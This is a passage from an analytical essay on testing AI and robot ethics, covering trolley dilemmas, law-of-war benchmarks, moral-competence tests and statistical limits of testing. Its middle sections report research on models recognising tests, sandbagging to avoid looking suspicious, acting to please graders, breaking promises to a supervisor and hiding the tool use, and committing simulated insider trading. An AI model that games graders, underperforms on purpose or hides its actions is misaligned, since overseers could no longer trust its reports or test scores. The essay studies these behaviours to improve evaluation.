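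LaCroix also thinks that using dilemmas as test items is a category mistake, because dilemmas have no right answer by design. In one that Philippa Foot introduced while writing about abortion, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man, although the numbers are the same. Philosophers change such cases bit by bit to find out which feature changes people's minds, and then look for an explanation. LaCroix therefore thinks that a tester who marks one answer as correct has misunderstood what dilemmas are for.

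This goes too far, because philosophers can design a case to be hard but can't make it have no right answer just by intending that. If there are moral facts, one of them may settle whether to divert the trolley. People can also use a dilemma for a purpose its inventor didn't have in mind. LaCroix allows in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as a check if someone established that a particular moral theory was correct. The problem with using the Moral Machine as a benchmark is therefore that nobody has established the correct answers, which would be just as much of a problem for other kinds of test item.

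Dilemmas could be useful even without a list of correct answers. Testers could show a car's software the same crash twice, changing only whether the pedestrian wears a suit, and see whether the car's choice changes. If it does, clothing affects who lives, and the manufacturer would have to justify that, even though the test wouldn't establish what the car ought to do.

A better reason to keep dilemmas out of most of a test is that they poorly represent what goes wrong. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or another object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car never faced a choice between two lives, so a perfect score on the Moral Machine would not have prevented her death.

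### Law as the standard

Law avoids some of these problems. Governments have written it down, lawyers have procedures for arguing about it, and people can use it to settle what a soldier may do without proving that moral facts exist. ASIMOV officially uses the Defense Department's five principles, but its planned scenarios also draw on the law of war. The draft scale by Arkin and colleagues starts from legal compliance.

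Two rules matter most for attacks. The rule of distinction, in Article 48 of the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I, requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A civilian bridge can therefore become a military objective when tanks start to cross it.

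The rule of proportionality, in Article 51, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose that 20 civilians are on a bus crossing the bridge. Destroying the bridge just before an enemy offensive might save a city, while destroying it after the enemy has retreated would gain almost nothing. The same 20 deaths could be lawful in the first case and excessive in the second. The treaty has no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and the two are hard to compare on a single scale, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

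US forces have used the number of civilians an attack is expected to kill to decide who must approve it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) explains that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold was reportedly 35. A strike below these thresholds was not necessarily lawful, since one expected to kill five civilians could still be disproportionate.

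Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, describes three difficulties for a machine that has to follow the law:

- Rules differ in kind. Some are as specific as a computer command, while others are very general. Some forbid, some require and some permit.
- Words are vague. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. With a high standard of what is reasonable, the rule is very strict, and with a low one it hardly restricts anything.
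- Rules depend on each other. A 1907 treaty forbids killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers generally read as a ban on assassination, though nobody could work that out from the sentence alone.

Schieman takes seriously the objection that a weapon doesn't need to follow rules as long as it complies with them. A drone that never attacks civilians complies with the rule of distinction even if nothing inside it represents that rule. Schieman worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only something close to the law. For instance, it might learn to avoid civilians in most circumstances, when it should never target them.

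Testers can score a machine on compliance alone. But they still face Schieman's difficulties, because whoever writes the answer key has to interpret "reasonable" and fit the rules together. If they can't do that consistently, the score will be unreliable however good the machine is.

A system could score perfectly on legal compliance and still do wrong. Schieman describes counter-insurgency operations in which the rules of engagement allowed soldiers to attack civilian vehicles that appeared to be collecting the wounded. The vehicles did not display the protected red cross or red crescent, and enemies had used such vehicles to recover weapons. A lawful attack could therefore kill someone who was only trying to get a wounded person to a doctor.

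### Two tests against the law of war

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three language models. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented nations through 14 turns of an air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

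| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets, and LLaMA did so in most of its simulations. The region made little difference to the civilian strikes. A program that chose its actions at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets per simulation, so even LLaMA mostly avoided them. But a single deliberate attack on a hospital full of patients would still be a terrible crime if a commander ordered it. The models' choices also grew worse as the war went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5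 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

The test covers only part of the rule of distinction. The models chose from a menu that already labelled the civilian targets, so they never had to work out which targets were civilian, which is often the hard part in a real war. A commercial airport counts as civilian on Drinkall's menu, but it could become a military objective if fighter jets started using it.

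Drinkall presents the death figures as a measure of moral risk. They don't measure proportionality, because they leave out what an attack would achieve, and the average is a poor measure even of moral risk. An attack on the hospital counts as 210 deaths and an attack on a bridge as 5. A model that destroyed one hospital would average 210 deaths per attack. If it also destroyed 20 bridges, its average would drop to about 15, although it would have killed 100 more people. Total deaths would be a better measure.

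In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the harder task of drafting a plan of action for each of 136 scenarios. They based the scenarios on real conflicts since 1945 and removed names and places. Three experts in military law turned the relevant rules into checklists. The proportionality checklist compares the expected advantage with the expected harm in light of earlier cases. Three language models then applied the checklists and decided each legal question by majority vote.

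Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met 92.0% of the legal requirements, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often authorised attacks on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these sites were protected. Compressing one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, to use less memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total.

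Five of the models could reason at length before answering, and this raised their scores by an average of 3.8 points. Li and colleagues think most violations happen because models fail to notice that a rule applies, since models that mentioned more of the relevant rules also complied more often. That may be right, but large models did better than small ones on both measures, so the correlation could reflect general ability.

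The checklists made the marking more consistent. On 27 scenarios that human experts had also judged, five language models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists, and 71.1% when they used their own legal judgement. But the checklists still depend on the judgement of the experts who wrote them, and another panel might set a different threshold for "excessive". A useful next step would be to have a second panel write its own checklists and score the same plans again.

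The ranking warrants caution for two further reasons. First, the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested. Claude and GPT-5.4 each disagreed with the experts on 2 of the 27 scenarios, an error rate of about 7%, which is twice the gap between the two models' scores. The published error rates also imply that both of Claude's mistakes were violations that it marked as lawful. Second, the scores cover only the scenarios that a model agreed to answer, so a model that refused every difficult scenario could score 100%. GPT-5.4 refused 25 of the 136.

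Neither set of results is enough to decide whether a model would obey the law better than people do. Arkin has argued since 2009 that robotic weapons needn't be perfect, because soldiers also break the law and a machine would only have to do better. To use that argument, a buyer needs to know how trained officers would do on the same test. Drinkall acknowledges that his test has no baseline for acceptable behaviour. He also points out that the law of war binds only people. A commander who approves a model's plan can therefore break that law, but the model itself can't.

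### Whether the attempt is worth making

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks ethics is unsuited to scoring. "It isn't quantitative," he told The New Republic in an interview about ASIMOV. A program can practise chess billions of times, but people develop moral character over a lifetime by sometimes making poor decisions and learning from them.

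Asaro may well be right about character, but testers can count bad actions without knowing how people become good, just as an employer can count a cashier's thefts. The count wouldn't show whether the cashier is honest or just afraid of the camera, and a weapon's score has the same limit. Asaro's point is also a warning about training, because an armed drone that learns from a poor decision might have killed a family, while a person who does so has usually hurt someone's feelings or lost some money.

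Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, gave the magazine a more modest defence of the programme. She thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics, and she didn't claim that DARPA thinks one can.

That is a reasonable aim for research, but meeting DARPA's targets wouldn't settle the question, since a benchmark could do so without measuring ethics. A better experiment would ask separate groups of lawyers, soldiers and civilians from several countries to write answers for the same scenarios. If the groups disagreed even on the easy scenarios, that would be good evidence for Asaro's side.

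### What a label can fix

Many of these objections are to calling a score "ethical", so a more exact label would answer them. "This car agreed with most Moral Machine players in 90% of crashes" can be true even if there are no moral facts, and readers can accept it without believing that the players were right. The same goes for "This model met 92% of the requirements on a checklist by three military lawyers". Such labels avoid both the argument from moral realism and the complaint about presenting survey results as moral truth.

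The label has to include both the standard and the test. Drinkall and Li et al. both used the law of war, but one counted simulations with a civilian strike and the other counted requirements met, so their percentages aren't comparable. Even with a precise label, the judge may miss violations, the testers may have left out situations, and the standard itself may be bad.

Precise labels also make it harder to provide the promised common scale. Suppose a drone scores 92% on the law of war and a care robot scores 92% on the rules about patients' rights. The scores come from different tests, so the matching numbers are no reason to think the machines are equally ethical. To compare them, someone would have to decide how an unlawful attack compares with ignoring a patient's refusal of medicine, and neither set of rules covers that comparison.

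## What a passed ethics test shows about a system

With a precise label, a buyer knows which standard a system met and in which test, but not why. The reason matters when the system faces a situation that the testers left out. Julia Haas and colleagues addressed this in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained to his university's news service that their main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate (UAB Reporter, 2026). May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

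### Two robots with the same score

Suppose two care robots take a test in which patients refuse their tablets 500 times. In the test, every dangerous refusal involves heart medicine and every harmless one involves vitamins. One robot works out how much harm the missed dose could do and how soon. The other calls the physician whenever the label is for heart medicine. Both score 500 out of 500, and nobody could tell them apart from their answers.

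The two robots behave differently when the label is no longer a good guide to the danger. If a patient refuses an antibiotic for a serious infection, only the first robot calls the physician. If another patient refuses her heart tablet because a nurse gave her one an hour ago, the second robot wakes the physician unnecessarily. On a ward where only the tested situations came up, the robots might never behave differently, and patients would be equally well off with either.

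Competence therefore matters to a buyer mainly as evidence of how a system will behave in cases outside the test. Haas and colleagues give much the same reason for testing competence, calling proof of it "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They also think such proof would help the public trust a system, because people could learn how and why it responded as it did.

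*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses "moral competence" in a weaker sense, to mean the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and reach suitable judgements. It treats acting for moral reasons separately, as moral agency. By this definition of competence, someone who knows exactly why it is wrong to rob pensioners but does it anyway could be morally competent. Passing a test of this kind of competence therefore doesn't show what a system will do.

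### Why good answers are weak evidence

A language model has processed a vast number of moral arguments, so it may pass a test by reproducing what people wrote about similar cases. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. An examiner can deal with a student who has memorised last year's exam by writing new questions, but for language models Haas and colleagues want new questions that are also designed so that the expected answer is wrong. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that had only learned to link complicated family relationships with incest might condemn the arrangement without taking account of what had happened.

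A second difficulty is that many considerations interact in a moral case, and a small change may or may not matter. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that a model's answer changes only when it should. They also want testers to vary the format, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short written reply.

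*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies part of this idea by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when testers change a morally irrelevant detail. The check doesn't use a second language model to grade the first one's moral judgement, so testers don't need to know beforehand that the grader is competent. It can expose an unstable model, but a model that always overlooks the patient's fear would pass.

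The third problem, pluralism, has two sides. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for different cultures. Freire and colleagues emphasise that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them, which they consider the most serious of the three problems.

Some tests reward this flexibility. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 150 cases in which models must reason according to one of five named moral theories. On average, models met 65.9% of the requirements when they had to reason like Kant, who based ethics on duty, and 64.8% when they had to reason like Bentham, who judged acts by their consequences. A model that does well on both can argue that a nurse must never lie to a patient and also that she should lie whenever it helps. Neither argument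 helps much in predicting what the model will tell a patient when nobody has assigned it a theory.

### When nobody points out what matters

A typical test case describes somebody stealing, lying or saving a life, omits irrelevant details such as the weather, and ends with the question of what to do. Whoever wrote it has already picked out what matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also object that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements. A model could match them by predicting popular opinion, including popular mistakes.

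In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divided moral competence into five skills:

- noticing which features of a situation matter morally
- judging how much each feature matters, by dividing 100 points among them
- explaining why each feature matters
- combining these reasons into an overall judgement
- noticing what further information could affect the judgement.

Researchers ran two experiments with six language models. In each, members of the public answered the same 12 cases as the models, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each case. Almost 600 other people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each skill.

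The first experiment used cases from published collections. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill, and several did better. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest lead on noticing what mattered, where the researchers estimated it would beat the human answer about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases, removed morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts. The weakest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win only about 41% of comparisons. The models were still about as good as people at explaining why a fact mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

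A care robot works in conditions like those of the second experiment. If a patient refuses her tablet because she is afraid, nobody tells the robot the reason. The clue might be one line about vomiting on Tuesday, in a log that also covers meals, visitors and a broken lamp. Software that reasons well about a fear when someone points it out could still miss that line.

However, the cases in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment were new as well as cluttered. The models may have done worse on them because they had seen the earlier, published cases in training, because nobody had pointed out the relevant facts, or both. Running the new cases with and without the clutter would separate these explanations. The judges also didn't rate professional philosophers' answers above the public's on any skill, so either the philosophers had no advantage on these cases or ordinary judges couldn't see it.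 All six models are now old, so the study's method is more useful today than its ranking.

On missing information, four models beat the human answers in the first experiment, but only Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage in the second. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers asked every system directly whether it needed more information. A robot could answer that question well and still never ask a patient why she is refusing. Testers can find out whether it would ask by counting how often it stops to do so before acting.

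### The dispute over MoReBench

Researchers also have to check whether the tests themselves are sound. Zhu and Lazar attribute the low scores on MoReBench to flaws in the benchmark rather than in the models, partly because models did much better when they wrote the lists of points themselves. Whether Zhu and Lazar are right depends on how the marking works.

Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). Chiu and colleagues chose an automated judge, a language model that cost about one-eightieth as much to run as the most accurate one. The chosen model scored about 76 out of 100 in its worst category on a common measure of agreement with human graders.

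Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the reasoning that models write before their final answers. On average, this reasoning met 81% of the points about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Small models often outscored larger ones from the same company. The researchers think this may be because small models write out more of their steps, which gives them more chances to meet a point. They therefore published a second score that corrects for length by giving reasoning twice as long half the credit for meeting the same points.

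They also had experts write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. The best answers averaged 0.53 out of 1, and a second group's best answers, which argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The similar averages suggest that the benchmark doesn't favour one side of a dilemma. If good answers by experts lose nearly half the marks, a model that loses marks isn't necessarily bad at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar complain that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's. This comparison supports their side of the dispute, though it covers only 30 dilemmas.

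Zhu and Lazar complain that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's own rule that each point should be something most good answers would include. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because Chiu and colleagues also told the philosophers to make their points specific to the dilemma, and following both instructions must have been difficult. For example, one philosopher wanted an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist without a clear way forward. Zhu and Lazar's rewritten version only requires an answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. An answer that recommended discussing other treatments would probably pass the new version and fail the old one.

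The figure of 44% also depends on which judge applies the rule. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4, the strictest of three AI judges they compared on 100 dilemmas. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 rejected about 48% of the philosophers' points, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 43% and Kimi K2.5 rejected 30%. All three rejected the same 24%. All three also found that the philosophers followed the rule less well than any of 14 language models did, so that result doesn't depend on a single judge, although AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write.

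The rewriting raised scores partly by removing unfair demands and partly, it seems, by making the exam easier. In a case about a student who wants to take a German shepherd to college, a philosopher required an answer to assess honestly whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for a large dog. A model's list only required an answer to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The same answer failed the philosopher's requirement but passed the model's, which could be met by mentioning the dog's welfare without assessing it.

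This also affects how to interpret the results for very small models. Lists written by four of them captured 81 to 86% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the 84 to 89% captured by three leading models. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. That may be partly right, since people have written a lot about the ordinary moral considerations in friendships, hospitals and offices.

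A less flattering explanation is that a broad list matches almost anything. "Considers the effects on everyone involved" could get credit for points about the therapist, the dog and the student's roommate. Zhu and Lazar's data give this some support. Of the points that only the models made, about 45% concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and many of these would suit nearly any dilemma. The philosophers' unique points more often concerned particular consequences. In a case about a journalist who may write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations, only the philosopher noted that the other members may be blameless, while the model suggested consulting an editor.

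When Zhu and Lazar used a computer measure of similarity in meaning instead of an AI judge, only 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close match in the models' lists. The true share is probably higher, because the measure misses some matches that are worded differently, but 53.5% is far below 89%. A simple control would be to give the AI judge a list written for a different dilemma. If the judge found that a list about the dog covered 60% of the points about the band, the 86% covered by the right list would be much less impressive.

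The safest conclusion is that models can name the usual considerations in a written dilemma. The benchmark's rule is a drawback for a buyer worried about unanticipated risks, because the most important consideration may be one that most good answers leave out.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested, and it needs no moral understanding to do so. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anybody intending it.

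*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives examples from tests in which a model had to choose between what users wanted and what a grader (an automatic process that scores a model's work) favoured. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the choice as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. A tester who looked only at the code would have concluded that both models cared about users. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often models reason this way.

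Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence from the documents Anthropic published with its 2026 models. In one case, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

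The share of ethics tests that the model recognises could be considerably higher than that 5%. Højmark and colleagues suspect that ambiguous moral scenarios make models think more about grading than routine coding does. In their tests on two versions of OpenAI's o3, the models discussed graders in their written reasoning in 30 to 32% of runs and took a final action aimed at a grader in 39 to 42%. But these tests were designed to bring out such behaviour, so the figures may be higher than in ordinary use.

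Recognising a test isn't misconduct in itself. A nurse who notices an inspector may go on treating her patients as before. Testers need to know whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and they can't always find out by reading its reasoning.

### Training to please a grader

Companies train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model produce the same outputs, as the two care robots did.

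Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
2. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
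3. Both copies then did the same coding job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job.
4. The researchers compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

They did this with an early and a late version of o3, both from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
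|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A tester who examined only the late copy that expected the grader to reward honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and the model would have looked fairly honest. The other copy, which differed only in the documents it had trained on, kept the promise 13% of the time. The high score was mostly due to what the model believed about the grader.

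The researchers checked their method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three of four coding tests, its results suggested that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards pleasing the grader. The researchers think this version hadn't learned its role very well, which is plausible, but that explanation also favours their method.

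Other results were similar to those of the promise experiment. The late version of o3 was also much more sensitive to beliefs about the grader in a task that gave it an incentive to falsify reports. The grader's influence on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, grew during training on average across 14 tests, though the growth was unclear on some of them. A version of the open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed coding preferences. The average gap between its two copies was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

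The percentages come from versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release. The documents also changed more than beliefs about the grader. With the early version, even the documents in favour of finishing the task reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies that had both trained on such documents partly corrects for this. The experiment is still strong evidence that training can make apparently ethical behaviour depend on who the system thinks is marking it.

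A buyer who can't retrain a model can't repeat the experiment, but the developer can, and can also examine the model's internals. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. Buyers could reasonably ask for results like these alongside an ethics score.

### Saying and doing

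The late version of o3 also shows how little a system's words may reveal about its actions. In one run, it promised never to use the editing tool, then used it and didn't tell the supervisor. It broke this promise at roughly the same high rate before and after the researchers trained it on invented documents.

A promise isn't a moral opinion, though, and testers more often ask models for opinions. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) studied what nine models did when they could act by using a software tool. The models had three invented jobs:

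- A monitoring agent detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about privacy or, as the company prefers, send a link to the policy.

Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each job with different wording but the same morally relevant facts. They also raised the stakes in five steps and ran each combination 100 times. At the same level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, it changed the rate by more than 50 points in at least one job.

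The researchers didn't ask the models what an agent ought to do, but their result limits how useful the answer could be for predicting behaviour. If an agent acts almost every time with one wording and almost never with another, a single stated opinion can't predict what it will do in both cases.

The scoring system doesn't define which choice is right in the difficult cases. A model does well if its choices stay the same when a case is reworded, don't switch back and forth as the stakes rise, and aren't close to a coin toss. It must also pick the option everyone affected wants when they all agree and the authorities allow it. The overall score is the fourth root of the four results multiplied together, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

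| Model | Chemical leak | Privacy question | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

A good result in one job did not predict a good result in another. Gemini was almost perfect on the chemical leak but nearly the worst on privacy.

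As with the test of whether models can rank moral wrongs, it is easier to show that a model is consistent than that it is competent. Several smaller models did well on the chemical leak scenario by doing what the engineer asked, regardless of how serious the danger was. A few lines of code that intervened when the engineer asked, unless somebody said there was no need, could get a perfect score without representing anything about the school or the wildlife that the leak might poison.

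Claude Sonnet's score on the privacy question, the highest of any model, is also less impressive than it looks. The model was very consistent because it almost always gave the customer a direct answer, but by the researchers' formula it chose the wrong option in about 28% of the runs where everyone agreed on the right one. In some runs it gave details even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

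Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models aren't currently the kind of thing that people can meaningfully align with human values. Three dilemmas in which both choices were meant to be defensible don't support so strong a conclusion. Careful people may also change their minds about a close call when it is described differently, and the study didn't test any people for comparison. The models also responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was tiny, and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

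A more direct test would present the same case twice, once as a question about what the agent should do and once as a task to carry out with working tools. Testers could then report how often the action matched the answer across several wordings. They should use the product's own tools and settings, because both can strongly affect behaviour. Libert and colleagues cite research in which models took more dangerous actions when researchers gave the tools names that sounded more harmless.

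They also ran an older test that tempts a model into illegal insider trading, changing only the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. A company that tested DeepSeek at 0 and then ran it at 0.6 would have underestimated how often it broke the law by a factor of about ten.

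## Unanticipated risks and how much testing can rule out

A company that tests DeepSeek at the wrong temperature can correct its mistake, because it already knows to look for insider trading. Risks that nobody has listed are harder to test for. Fairly simple mathematics can put limits on some of these risks, but for others more testing doesn't help.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries parcels along pavements to people's front doors. Its testers log the robot's position, its collisions and whether each parcel arrives. Then three things happen that nobody on the team predicted.

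In one street, the robot hits a man who is carrying a large mirror. This is a new instance of a known kind of failure, because the testers knew that the robot might fail to recognise a person and had tried it with umbrellas, prams and fancy dress, but not with mirrors.

Two robots meet in a narrow alley. Each stops to let the other go first, and they stand there for forty minutes while a woman in a wheelchair waits to get out. Nobody had thought of this kind of failure, but anyone who read the position log would see two robots standing still in the same place and realize that something had gone wrong.

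Suppose a delivery robot replaces a postman who used to bring parcels to an old man living alone. The postman would have worried if nobody came to the door, but the robot just leaves the parcel on the step and logs a delivery. One morning the man is lying on his kitchen floor with a broken hip, and the robot logs the delivery as usual. The harm goes unrecorded because the testers never thought of a delivery as a visit, so they counted every run like this as a success.

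A district nurse would probably have asked at the first meeting whether the company owes the man a visit, though people may disagree about the answer. The harm was therefore unanticipated only by the people who designed the robot and its tests.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Car makers already have a standard that deals with situations nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers dangers that arise even though no part of a vehicle is broken. For example, a working camera may miss a pedestrian in low sun. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

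Engineers who use the standard sort scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the scenarios cause hazardous behaviour. Applied to the delivery robot, the four areas might look like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: an empty pavement on a clear day | Area 4: a street carnival that the robot would cross safely |
| Hazardous | Area 2: a kerb hidden under snow | Area 3: a man carrying a mirror |

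According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The number of scenarios in each category does not measure its risk, because one hazardous scenario that occurs every morning can pose more risk than a thousand that occur once a century.

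*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds the standard's definitions of "hazard" and "hazardous event" ambiguous, so two companies could count them differently.

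Engineers also have to decide in advance what they will accept, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and which behaviour counts as hazardous. The standard therefore presumes, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) puts it, that "complete-enough specifications" are possible before deployment. The man with the mirror fits neatly into area 3. The old man's delivery doesn't, because the engineers know that scenario very well and would put it in area 1. (Strictly, the standard covers mass-produced road vehicles, so a pavement robot may fall outside it anyway.)

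### What a clean record rules out

If the robot fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that it completes n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, testers would see at least one failure in n runs more than 95% of the time. When n is large, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

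A thousand clean runs therefore allow a failure rate of up to 0.3%. For a fleet that makes a million deliveries a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean runs.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent, they resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. If the testers miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. Independence matters even more in simulation, where a program like the one in REBAR can expand a single scene into tens of thousands. If a thousand runs are ten scenes with a hundred trivial variations each, they are in effect ten runs, and the upper bound is 26%.

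The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

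Showing that the cars are safer than people would be harder. If they were in fact 20% safer, the same hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

The figures in years are now mainly of historical interest, since they depend on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. The figures in miles still hold, but they apply to one version of the software. A maker that changes the software every month can add the months' mileage together only if it has good reason to think that the changes didn't affect safety. Road deaths are also unusually easy to count, whereas a delivery robot that treats somebody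 unfairly may leave no record of it.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The 3/n rule works for a failure that testers already know how to recognise, while Good-Turing estimation addresses kinds of failure they have not yet seen. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German Enigma codes. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating each kind of behaviour as a species that testers might discover.

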